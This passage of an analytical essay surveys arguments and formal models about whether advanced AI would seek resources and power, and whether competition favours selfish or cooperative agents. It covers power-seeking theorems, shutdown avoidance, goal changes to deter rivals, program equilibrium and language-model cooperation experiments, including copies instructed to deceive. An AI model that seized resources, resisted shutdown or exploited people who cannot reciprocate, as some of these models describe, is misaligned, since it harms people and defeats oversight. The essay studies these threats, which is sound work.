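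Omohundro assumes that such a system would remove inconsistencies in what it wants. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it pays £100 for each move, after three moves it will be back where it began and £300 poorer. An agent that could rewrite itself would want to remove this flaw, and would then choose whatever it expected to serve its goals best. Bostrom is less sure that agents would remove every inconsistency, since some do little harm if nobody exploits them.

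Bostrom agrees, though, that even modest goals could lead an agent to acquire resources. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use material from other planets to build defences. But this depends on resources being easy to acquire. An agent without advanced technology might find that gathering more wasn't worth the effort, and one that started late might find that its rivals had already taken everything. Bostrom also admits that we don't fully understand how the presence of other superintelligences would change an agent's reasons.

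Zador and LeCun argued that AI has no survival instinct because it didn't evolve as people did. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, reply to this kind of argument in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*. They describe an AI system that sends a robot across a street to fetch coffee and keeps it away from trucks, because a crushed robot can't fetch coffee. Humans protect themselves partly by instinct, but an AI system could do the same by planning. They say that the danger comes from this behavior, whatever the reason for it.

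The coffee example is more convincing about survival than about wealth. A robot that wants to fetch one cup has reason to avoid trucks, but no obvious reason to acquire property. Several researchers have therefore tried to work out mathematically when an agent would go on to acquire more resources.

### A model of taking what is useful

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent tries to maximise its utility, which is the sum of the values it gives to the final states of the regions:

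U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same value. The theorem-prover, for example, might be indifferent to the region where people live.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a region that gives back all the resources it uses and produces some new ones. Building solar panels can be a cheap lunch, since the panels eventually repay the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems:

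1. Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would need only resources that one of its best plans leaves idle. Then at least one of its best plans takes resources from that region.
2. Let u be the most the agent can achieve elsewhere without resources from the region. If a cheap lunch in the region would pay for a plan that achieves more than u elsewhere, then *all* of the agent's best plans take resources from the region.
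3. Suppose the agent does care about the region, and the best state of the region is worth Δ more to it than the worst. All of its best plans still take resources from the region if these would let it achieve more than u + Δ elsewhere.

The third theorem has a short proof. If the agent takes nothing, it gets at most u elsewhere plus the value of the region's best state. If it takes the resources, it gets more than u + Δ elsewhere, plus at least the value of the region's worst state. The worst state's value plus Δ equals the best state's value, so taking the resources is better.

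Suppose the theorem-prover can prove 100 theorems without the land where people live and 130 with it. If it is indifferent to people, it takes the land. If it values people keeping the land as much as 20 theorems, it still takes the land, because 130 is more than 120. If it values this as much as 40 theorems, it leaves them alone. So a little benevolence might not protect people from an agent with a lot to gain.

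An agent might also care about a region but want something different for it than people do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", whose regions are rows of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit to get a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a digit. Suppose people live in a region that reads 0110 and want to keep it that way, while the agent wants as many 1s as possible in another region that reads 0000. Using only its own region, the agent would have to burn two 0s to turn the other two into 1s. If it burns all four of the people's digits instead, it can turn all four of its own 0s into 1s. Even if it wanted 1s in both regions, it would still disrupt the people's pattern, because it would have a use for at least one of their 0s.

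In this model, the agent trades with people only while it gains more from trade than it could by taking their resources. It could also take resources from both space and Earth, so the fact that space contains far more energy doesn't by itself mean that a powerful AI would ignore us. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say we would have to show that Earth's resources weren't worth collecting, which is hard to believe when each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day.

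The model leaves out some things that might restrain a real agent. Its agent acts in every region at once and cares only about the final result, so taking the land never delays its work on theorems. It can also work out exactly which plan is best. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real systems would have to approximate, and that their model deals only crudely with rivals of similar strength.

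### Counting goals

The theorems apply to an agent whose goal gives it a use for the extra resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask how many goals are like that. In their model, the world consists of states that an agent can move between, and a goal is a "reward function" that gives each state a number. They define an agent's power as how well it could do from its current state, averaged over many possible goals:

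POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the current state s. V*(s, γ) is the total reward the agent can expect if it acts as well as possible, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, and E is the average over goals.

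Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, because that is the average reward. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4. More options give an agent a better chance of reaching a state it likes, whatever its preferences are.

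Most goals favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can shut down for good or stay on and settle in state A or state B. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, and its rewards for the three outcomes are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutting down is best in only two of the six possible orders. Swapping the rewards for shutting down and for A turns any goal that favours shutting down into one that favours staying on. Turner and colleagues use this kind of symmetry to prove that, in every set of goals formed by reordering the same rewards, at least half favour the choice with more options.

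A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises "at least half" to "at least three-quarters" in one small example. It also suggests perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately. The same reasoning would give that figure if staying alive led to 999,999 possible final states and dying led to one.

These results come from counting possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. If they gave an agent a large reward for shutting down when asked, it would have one of the rare goals that favour shutting down. Turner and colleagues say their results concern agents that act perfectly for a given goal, and that the theory still has to be extended to systems that learn. Keeping options open also isn't always selfish, because it needn't leave anyone else worse off. It becomes selfish when people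 want the same land or electricity, or want to turn the agent off.

### Gallow's objections

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that we can learn much from these arguments about what a superintelligence would do. He distinguishes the value of having something from the value of pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Likewise, a superintelligence that only wanted to bring you milk from the shop as soon as possible would be foolish to develop new technology first, because that would delay the milk.

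He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are picked at random. Her desires can concern every detail of the world, including how she gets what she wants. She might love calculating pi and hate interrupting her calculations to seize more computers. He proves that in any single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer option A to option B as the reverse, even if A is seizing the computers and B is leaving them alone.

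With three or more options, Gallow finds that Sia is more likely to choose the ones that leave less to chance. If her desires follow a bell curve, the spread of values that an option might have for her is proportional to

√(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the option's outcomes. An option with one certain outcome has a spread of 1. An option that could lead to any of four outcomes, with equal probability, has a spread of √(4 × 1/16) = 1/2. The certain option is more likely to be very good or very bad by Sia's standards, whereas good and bad outcomes tend to cancel out in the uncertain one. The certain option is therefore more likely to be the best of several. The bias is limited, because Gallow proves that in a choice between three options, Sia has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing any one of them.

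This bias doesn't clearly favour survival. Gallow points out that if Sia were very disruptive, keeping her alive might leave more to chance than ending her life. He also finds that she would tend to preserve her desires and to choose options that gave her more choices later. These biases can conflict, and in an online discussion Gallow said he had no idea which would outweigh the others in a particular decision.

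The bias towards later choices brings his view closer to that of Turner and colleagues than it first appears. Suppose Sia can shut down, or stay on and then choose one of nine projects. If all ten outcomes are certain and her desires are random, each is equally likely to be her favourite. Nine of the ten require her to stay on, so there is a 90 per cent chance that she stays on.

Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards power or resources. He is right that having more choices ahead does not always mean having more power or resources. An agent about to give all its money to one of fifty charities has more choices ahead of it than one that has locked its money in a ten-year bond. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably cause a catastrophe.

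In the same discussion, Gallow said that critics should look most closely at his decision to spread probability evenly over possible desires, which seems to be the crux. Most conceivable desires might have little to do with resources, but companies are unlikely to build a superintelligence for a goal as small as fetching one bottle of milk. They want profit, discoveries and military strength, all of which can absorb almost unlimited resources. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* says that arguments like Bostrom's also need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If raising the chance of success by one in a billion counts as promoting a goal, almost everything is worth pursuing a little, but that doesn't tell us what an agent would do first.

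Gallow's objections weaken the case that an AI with random goals would take over, but they also weaken the claim that we can't infer an agent's goals from its success. If few unselfish goals lead an agent to gather resources, an agent that has gathered many is more likely to be selfish, as in the example where the figure rose to 35 per cent.

### Acting selfishly without becoming selfish

Bostrom's point that agents have reason to preserve their final goals still holds when selfishness wins resources and influence. An AI whose final goal is to prove theorems would then have reason to copy selfish agents' behavior, but not to adopt their final goals.

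Suppose an AI whose final goal is to prove theorems can gather 100 units of computing power by behaving selfishly, and will eventually use all of them on theorems. If it adopted a selfish goal, it would use only 40 per cent of its computing power on theorems, perhaps because it could sell them. It would then need to gather more than 250 units to use more than 100 on theorems. But it can already do anything a selfish agent could do, so it is hard to see where the extra 150 units would come from.

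An agent could also have reason to change its final goals if other agents respond to them. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with an example. Suppose a rival can steal 30 units of resources from an AI that wants only to prove theorems. If the AI retaliated, it would lose another 20 units and the rival would lose 40. Retaliating after the theft would only leave the AI with less to spend on theorems, so the rival expects no retaliation and steals. If the AI gave itself a desire for revenge and let the rival see it, the rival would expect to lose more than it gained and would leave the AI alone. The AI could then prove more theorems than if it had kept its original goals. An agent might also change its goals to win others' trust, which could make it less selfish.

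In a stranger example from Gallow, Sia wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Each time she presses it, her only goal becomes to press the right button, and pressing the right button makes her want to press the left one again. She can keep her present goal only by never pressing the left button, which would leave that goal completely unmet. An agent can therefore have reason to change its goals even when nobody else is watching, although such cases are probably rare.

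*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that an agent can abandon a goal without being instrumentally irrational. Once the theorem-prover has stopped caring about theorems, it is no longer neglecting the means to anything it wants. This may be correct about what rationality requires. But if the theorem-prover has to choose between two versions of its own software, it still wants theorems when it chooses, and it can see which version will prove more of them. Even if an agent is free to drop its goals, that gives it no particular reason to replace them with selfish ones.

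A more serious weakness is that the argument assumes an agent with settled goals, which people often lack. Bostrom mentions that someone who decides to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake later, even if they don't especially like children now. Someone who takes a well-paid job in order to give money away might come to care about the money for its own sake.

Training could have a similar effect on an AI system. Suppose developers reward a system whenever it earns money. A system that wants money for its own sake and one that wants it to fund work on theorems might behave identically throughout training, so the rewards wouldn't favour either. But if the second system sometimes stopped earning to work on a theorem, developers would reward it less. Training or selection by developers could then produce a selfish goal even though no agent with settled goals would choose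 to adopt one.

### The patient altruist

Competition need not eliminate altruism if an altruistic agent can act just as acquisitively as a selfish one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). He imagines that he wants to fill the universe with happy people and you want to fill it with copies of yourself. He would gather resources as you did, or join others to stop you from expanding unchecked, and spend his share on making people happy later.

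Suppose two agents each start with £1 million and earn 5 per cent a year. One reinvests everything. The other gives away one percentage point of its return each year, so its wealth grows by only 4 per cent. After 100 years, they have

£1 million × 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ £131.5 million

£1 million × 1.04¹⁰⁰ ≈ £50.5 million

The giver's share of their combined wealth has fallen from half to about 28 per cent. It would be 13 per cent after 200 years and less than 1 per cent after 500 years, which looks like selection against generosity.

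But an altruist could reinvest everything for 100 years and then give away the whole £131.5 million. It would hold half of the total until then. The first giver's share shrinks because it gives early, and a selfish agent that spent one percentage point a year on luxuries would fall behind just as fast.

Even early giving need not reduce the influence of altruists as a group, provided the recipients share the giver's aims. The giver's donations add up to about £12.4 million. If the recipients invested this money at 5 per cent, it would be worth about £81 million by the end of the century. Together with the giver's own £50.5 million, that again makes £131.5 million.

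Christiano concludes that natural selection favours patience. Agents that care about the distant future will save more and plan further ahead, so they will eventually have most of the influence. He expects narrow self-interest to fade, because it is usually about the near future.

Christiano gives two reasons why this hasn't happened already. First, animals and people seldom work backwards from distant goals. An animal that only wanted its species to flourish in a million years wouldn't know what to do, whereas a simple urge to eat and mate works without any plan. He thinks organisations are similar, since those that value growth for its own sake grow more easily than those that have to justify it by some other aim. Second, people can't pass on their values reliably. Children disagree with their parents, and a charity's new employees bring their own ideas. An AI system that could plan and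 copy itself exactly would have neither problem.

Under these explanations, his hope could still fail if the first powerful AI systems are poor planners, or if their values change from one version to the next, because selection could then favour the ones that simply like expanding. In the discussion of *Why might the future be good?*, a reader asked whether agents with stable values could outcompete, or at least survive alongside, agents that planned less far ahead and whose values drifted. Christiano replied that a competitor that couldn't reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. The reader answered that the stable agents people could build in time might be too inefficient to survive the competition. Christiano also accepted that people's values might change in important ways during the transition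 to machine intelligence. He thought it more likely than not that we would handle this, but put the chance below 90 per cent.

He later called a version of the idea the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Roughly, the assumption is that whatever an AI with unwanted goals could do to gain lasting influence, people with similar resources could do too. People could copy an AI's strategies only if they had AI systems they could trust. Some strategies are also much harder for altruists to copy. A selfish agent could threaten to release a plague, but an agent that cared about the victims would lose much of what it wanted if it had to carry out the threat.

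Patience also harms everyone alive in the meantime. An AI system that planned to be generous in a thousand years might compete with people for land and electricity until then, and they would struggle to distinguish it from a selfish one.

### If competition never ends

Postponed giving works only if the altruist can eventually give. Hendrycks's argument that competition would eliminate every value except fitness is most likely to hold here. If a rival reinvests everything for ever, the altruist must either do the same and never help anyone, or start giving, even after a million years, and see its share shrink from then on.

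How much this matters depends on whether the altruist needs a large share of total wealth or only a large amount. After 500 years of growth at 4 per cent a year, the first giver would be about 330 million times richer than at the start, despite holding less than 1 per cent of the total. It could do enormous good if its property were secure, but it would lose everything if the rival could use its greater wealth to seize that property. Enforceable property rights might therefore preserve altruism even if competition never ended.

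Competition for new resources might also end. Bostrom notes that the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so eventually no spacecraft will be able to reach distant galaxies. Suppose two civilisations send out probes that build more probes wherever they land, and one wants only to spread while the other wants to create happy lives. The second could program its probes to spread as fast as possible and build homes for people only once there was nothing left to reach. If the extra instructions slowed its probes by one part in a trillion, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year over ten billion light-years, and the second civilisation would still end up with almost half of the reachable galaxies.

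It could even start building earlier in places far behind the frontier, because resources there would no longer help the probes at the edge. If expansion had no limit, even a trillionth would eventually be too much, and the faster probes would surround the slower ones. The second civilisation would also have to keep its probes' goals intact through many rounds of copying. Computers can compare spare copies and correct errors, so this should be much easier for probes than for animals.

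The second civilisation might still need to defend what it held after it reached the last galaxy. If defence took many more resources than attack, both sides might have to put everything into weapons for as long as the other existed, and the happy lives would never begin. If defence took few resources, perhaps because of the distances between stars, the altruists could devote most of what they had to their goal.

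Christiano's argument also doesn't favour altruists over every kind of selfish agent. An agent that wants as many copies of itself as possible a billion years from now is selfish but as patient as any altruist. If both plan equally well and neither can destroy the other, competition would leave their shares of resources roughly unchanged. The outcome would then depend on the goals and starting resources of the first powerful agents.

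## Whether unselfish goals can themselves be an advantage

A patient altruist can keep up with a selfish rival by copying its strategy. Some philosophers and economists argue that an unselfish agent can even overtake a selfish one, because others will offer it deals they would refuse a selfish agent. In repeated dealings, even a selfish agent has reason to behave well as long as its partners can retaliate. A single meeting in which an agent could cheat and get away with it is a harder test of the argument, because if trustworthy agents still earn more there, fear of retaliation can't be the reason.

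### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

David Hume described two farmers who need each other's help with the harvest and whose corn ripens on different days. Once the first farmer's corn is in the barn, he gains nothing by helping the second. If they will never deal with each other again, the second farmer expects him not to help her, so she doesn't help him, and both lose part of their crop.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier proposed a kind of agent that could escape this trap without caring about anyone else. A "straightforward maximiser" always does whatever best serves its goals at the time. A "constrained maximiser" will do its part in a joint plan even when it could gain by backing out, but only if the plan is fair and the agent expects to end up better off than if everyone acted separately. It therefore returns the favour after its own corn is safe, but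 doesn't help a farmer who is going to cheat.

Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, examines two arguments that Gauthier sets against each other. One favours the straightforward maximiser because, whatever other people do, it can do anything a constrained maximiser can and also cheat when that benefits it. The other favours the constrained maximiser because people who can see an agent's disposition will help it and refuse to help a straightforward maximiser. The first argument assumes that other people's behaviour is fixed, so it fails if they can read the agent's disposition. Gauthier thought people are "translucent", meaning that others can read them better than chance but not perfectly.

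Many critics accept that such a disposition can be worth having but deny that this makes acting on it rational. Suppose a firm pays a man £1 million to take a pill that will make him want to burn a £50 note on his birthday. Taking the pill is sensible, but burning the note still gains him nothing. Gauthier himself had given up the idea of constrained maximisation by 2013. The objection matters less for machines, because a developer can build an agent that keeps its deals whether or not doing so is rational.

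### Frank's blushers

The economist Robert Frank made a similar argument about feelings in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987). He points out that a blush can expose a lie, but someone known to blush has a great advantage where others need to trust them.

Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* explains the theory with a puzzle from the economist Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper wants to free his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She promises not to, but he doesn't believe her because she would lose nothing by breaking her promise. Schelling suggested that she confess to a terrible crime of her own, so that each could ruin the other. Few victims have such a crime to confess, but the kidnapper could also trust her promise if he could see that she couldn't bear to break her word.

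Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, explains that guilt can stop people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger can make them punish a cheat even when they lose more by punishing than they recover. Such anger serves the same purpose as the visible desire for revenge that an AI might give itself to deter theft. Neither feeling has to involve concern for the other person, since someone might keep a promise only to avoid feeling guilty.

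Gauthier's agent keeps its original goals and limits how it pursues them, whereas Frank's agent has different goals, such as being honest. Frank's theory is therefore the more direct challenge to premise 3, that powerful AI systems will have selfish goals. If selection can favour agents that want to be honest, it need not favour agents that care only about themselves.

### How well cooperators must recognise each other

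Suppose that agents meet at random and play a single prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A share p of them are conditional cooperators and the rest always defect. When two conditional cooperators meet, they recognise each other with probability a and both cooperate. Otherwise both defect. When a conditional cooperator meets a defector, it mistakes the defector for a cooperator with probability e, and gets 0 while the defector gets 5. If it makes no mistake, both get 1. The average scores are

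conditional cooperator: p(1 + 2a) + (1 − p)(1 − e)

defector: p(1 + 4e) + (1 − p)

Subtracting the second from the first shows that conditional cooperators do better when

p(2a − 4e) > (1 − p)e

If half the agents are conditional cooperators, they outscore the defectors only when a is more than 2.5 times e. With a = 0.8 and e = 0.2, the cooperators average 1.7 points and the defectors 1.4. If defectors became better at passing for cooperators and e rose to 0.4, the cooperators would average 1.6 and the defectors 1.8.

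| Share of conditional cooperators | a must be more than |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 2.06e |
| 50 per cent | 2.5e |
| 10 per cent | 6.5e |
| 1 per cent | 51.5e |

When cooperators are rare, they seldom meet one another, so they gain little to offset their mistakes. Even when they are common, they have to be at least twice as likely to recognise a fellow cooperator as to mistake a defector for one. Agents that trust everyone (a = e = 1) always do worse than defectors.

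The numbers a and e can change. In *The Rational Bully*, the economist David Friedman argues that most people are bad liars, so the easiest way to seem honest is to be honest. But if everyone were honest, employers would stop checking, and a moderately good liar could then steal while collecting the higher wage paid to honest workers.

Suppose a perfect check on a partner takes 0.2 points from a cooperator's score but saves the cooperator 1 point whenever the partner is a defector. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than one partner in five is a defector, so cooperators stop checking once they make up more than 80 per cent of the population. Defectors then get 5 points from every cooperator they meet and spread until checking is worthwhile again. So trustworthiness can be an advantage without driving out cheats. If checks took fewer points, fewer cheats would survive, but the cheats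 might also learn to pass them, just as programs in Harris's model gain by deceiving their evaluators.

### When others can see what an agent wants

Economists have developed models in which agents inherit preferences and act on them, while selection rewards only the material payoffs that result. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, uses a lake where two people fish. A person who puts in effort x while the other puts in effort y gets

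w(x, y) = (10 − y/2)x − x²

When two people fish and each wants only the largest payoff for themselves, each chooses an effort of 4 and gets 16. A spiteful person subtracts half the other person's payoff from his own when he decides how hard to fish. If his selfish partner can see this, she expects him to fish hard and cuts her effort to 3.87. He chooses an effort of 4.52 and gets 16.02, slightly more than he would get if both were selfish, and she gets 14.98.

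So selfishness can lose to spite, which is worse. With these payoffs, spite spreads until about 13 per cent of the population are spiteful, and stops there because two spiteful people overfish and get only 14.81 each.

Replacing the minus sign in the formula with a plus turns the lake into a joint project, where each person's effort makes the other's more productive. Two selfish people now each put in 6.67 and get 44.44. An altruist who values her partner's payoff half as much as her own puts in 7.59. Her selfish partner responds by working harder, and she gets 44.47. Two altruists get 48 each, while a selfish person paired with an altruist gets 47.56. The altruist does better than a selfish person would with either kind of partner, so altruism takes over.

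A preference therefore benefits from being visible when it leads others to respond in useful ways, whether or not it is kind. The useful preference could be altruism in a research team and spite in a struggle over a limited supply of electricity. Aviad Heifetz and colleagues have proved that, in a broad class of games, some other preference can always invade a population of people who maximise their own payoffs.

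If nobody can see the newcomers' preferences, their advantage disappears. The spiteful newcomer would put in 4.5 while his partner kept her effort at 4, and he would get 15.75, less than the 16 that selfish people get. The altruist would put in 7.5 and get 43.75, less than the 44.44 that selfish people get in the same game. A hidden preference can change only its owner's choices, and selfish people already make the choice that maximises their own payoff.

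Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo (2001) and Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) found, under different assumptions, that evolution favours self-interest when preferences are hidden and agents meet at random. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) summarises both results. They count against the hope that honesty will be an advantage among AI systems whose goals nobody can read. But the models select for behaviour, and Alger and Weibull note that an agent with different preferences gets the same payoff as the others if it makes the same choices. An AI whose goal was to prove theorems would therefore survive as well as a selfish one if it always maximised its resources.

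### When like meets like

Alger and Weibull dropped the assumption of random meetings. They found that a partly moral agent, which they call *homo moralis*, can then resist selfish invaders even if nobody can see its preferences. It acts as if it were maximising

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) · w(x, y) + κ · w(x, x)

Here x is the agent's own strategy, y is its partner's, and w is the material payoff. The first part is what the agent gets, and the second is what it would get if its partner used the same strategy it does. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. An agent is purely self-interested if κ is 0, and at 1 it follows a version of Kant's rule that people should act only as they could want everyone to act.

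In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate. It values cooperating at 3 and defecting at

5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ

so it cooperates if κ is above 1/2. If it expects its partner to defect, it values cooperating at 3κ and defecting at 1, so it cooperates if κ is above 1/3. An agent with κ above 1/2 therefore cooperates whatever it expects.

That looks like a recipe for exploitation, and with random meetings it would be. But suppose a few defectors enter a population of these cooperators, and each defector has a probability σ of meeting another defector because like tends to meet like. The defectors average

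5(1 − σ) + σ = 5 − 4σ

which is less than the cooperators' 3 if σ is above 1/2. With σ = 0.6, for example, the defectors average 2.6. The moral agent's calculation has the same form as the invader's, with κ in place of σ. Alger and Weibull show that evolution favours a degree of morality equal to σ, which they call the index of assortativity. An agent with that degree of morality already chooses what would be best for a rare invader to choose, so the invader can't do better.

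People often deal with others like themselves, such as relatives, neighbours or members of the same religion. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) studies agents that choose their own partners. AI systems might deal with similar partners even more often than people do, if copies of one model did most of their business with one another.

Both parts of the formula concern the agent's own payoff, so *homo moralis* doesn't have an altruistic goal. Alger and Weibull also study games in which both players have the same options. The idea of everyone acting alike protects a person much less against a superintelligence, because the person couldn't do most of what the superintelligence could.

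### Programs that read each other

Software could also make dispositions visible. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson turned Gauthier's idea into simple programs that could examine one another's principles before they played. He thought Gauthier's agent was too generous, because it cooperated even with programs that would have cooperated whatever it did. Danielson preferred a "reciprocal cooperator", which cooperates only when that is necessary to get cooperation back, and exploits programs that cooperate with everyone.

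In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a program, and the programs read each other's code before playing once. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If one player replaced it with a program that always defects, both programs would defect, and that player would get 1 point instead of 3. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy would make the two programs defect against each other.

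Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, design programs that respond to what their opponent will do, however someone has written it. An obvious method is for each program to simulate the other, but then A simulates B simulating A, and neither ever finishes. Their FairBot looks for a mathematical proof instead. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots might seem as likely to defect as to cooperate, since each is waiting for the other. In fact they always cooperate:

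1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there were a proof of P, each FairBot could find a proof that the other cooperates. By its own rule, each would then cooperate, so P would be true.
3. The FairBots' system of logic can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So there is a proof of P, both FairBots find it, and both cooperate.

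A practical FairBot would search only for proofs up to a length limit, but the result still holds if the limit is high enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same reasoning to show that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium.

Barasz and colleagues regard FairBot as wasteful because it cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone. They prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows the points each program in the left-hand column gets.

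| | FairBot | PrudentBot | Constant cooperator | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Constant cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Constant defector** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

No program is best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes it for an arbitrary feature. Barasz and colleagues' example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with an opponent that always defects. They also say their results don't show that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Real agents can't rely on a perfect exchange of code, and the proofs might take far too long to find.

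Tournaments have supported this caution. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), reading opponents' code proved so fragile in a 2013 tournament that the leading programs ignored it. A later tournament instead gave programs a safe way to simulate their opponents.

### Tests with language models

Language models are better at reading unfamiliar code than those programs were. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

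Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies only to maximise their score, cooperative copies to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third kind to maximise it and deceive their opponent where that would help. After each match of ten rounds, the copies could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. All three kinds generally did best against the cooperative copies, which the other two kinds exploited moderately.

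The researchers used the average scores to calculate which kind of copy would spread under selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive copies could persist. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid, gaining 1 point for each coin of their own colour they collect and losing 2 when the opponent takes one of theirs. In this game, the copies that only maximised their score took over, and the cooperative and deceptive ones died out.

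These results give limited support to Gauthier and Frank. Cooperative instructions were sometimes compatible with success but didn't give a general advantage. Each match lasted ten rounds, so ordinary retaliation could explain some of the cooperation. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first match and later relied mainly on what had happened before. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a less hopeful finding from a 2026 benchmark, where models that reason better defect more readily when they meet only once.

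Developers can also train a model to have something like the preferences in Alger and Weibull's formula. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained one version of GPT-4o on the choices a purely self-interested player would make and another on the choices *homo moralis* would make. They then had the models set prices in a market with two sellers. When the instructions encouraged competition, the self-interested version charged the price at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone, while the moral version charged much less.

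By the formula, the moral version of the model should have charged more, since both sellers profit most if they both charge the monopoly price. Its training may have taught it a broader idea of fairness that included customers. That would be good for customers, but two sellers who both charge less than the self-interested price usually make less profit, so a market that rewarded profit might select against the moral version.

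### Commitment without a change of goals

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's models wrote short programs that a partner could read, but nobody could read the models themselves that way. Two companies could exchange every number inside their AI systems and still not know what either system's goals were. Better tools for examining models might change this, but a company would also need to check that the model it had examined was the one making the deal.

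An AI that wanted only to prove theorems could have a short program hold its payment and release the money once its trading partner had delivered. The partner could trust the program without knowing anything about the AI's goals. The AI would then get most of the advantage of being trustworthy and have no reason to change its final goals.

So the easier it is for agents to make binding commitments, the less they gain from being unselfish. Unselfish goals would matter most in dealings that no contract could cover, such as when one agent asks another for honest advice. Those are also the dealings where a partner most needs to know what the agent wants.

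A superintelligence might also read people easily while they could learn almost nothing about it. In the recognition example, people would then be as likely to trust a defector as a cooperator, so a would equal e. The condition for conditional cooperators to do better could then never hold, however many there were.

### Those who can't reciprocate

PrudentBot outscores FairBot only by exploiting programs that would have cooperated anyway. If one opponent in ten always cooperates and the rest are FairBots or PrudentBots, FairBot averages 3 points and PrudentBot averages 3.2. Selection would therefore favour PrudentBot, the less generous program, as long as any of the constant cooperators were left.

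Barasz and colleagues defend PrudentBot with a deliberately silly example. A man with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect his friends. The virus could mutate and make him much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, he and the virus are in a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet he feels no duty to repay it by spreading it. They add that he might negotiate with the virus if it could predict what he would do and mutate accordingly. People might be in the virus's position if they couldn't predict a superintelligence or make their own conduct depend on what it did.

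Gauthier's theory has a similar gap. It gives an agent no reason to avoid harming those who have nothing to offer, so it seems to leave animals, future generations and some disabled people unprotected. An AI system that followed it could keep every agreement with other AI systems and still take people's land.

Frank's account gives somewhat more hope, because people can't easily choose whom their feelings apply to. Someone who feels guilty about cheating a business partner will often feel guilty about cheating a stranger or hurting a dog, even though neither can repay kindness. If an AI system could become trustworthy only by acquiring a general concern for others, people might benefit from that concern even after they had nothing left to trade. But PrudentBot needs only one more proof than FairBot to identify opponents it can safely exploit. If advanced AI systems can become narrowly trustworthy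 as easily as these programs can, competition would give them little reason to become trustworthy more broadly.

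## Whether selfish people gain more power and wealth

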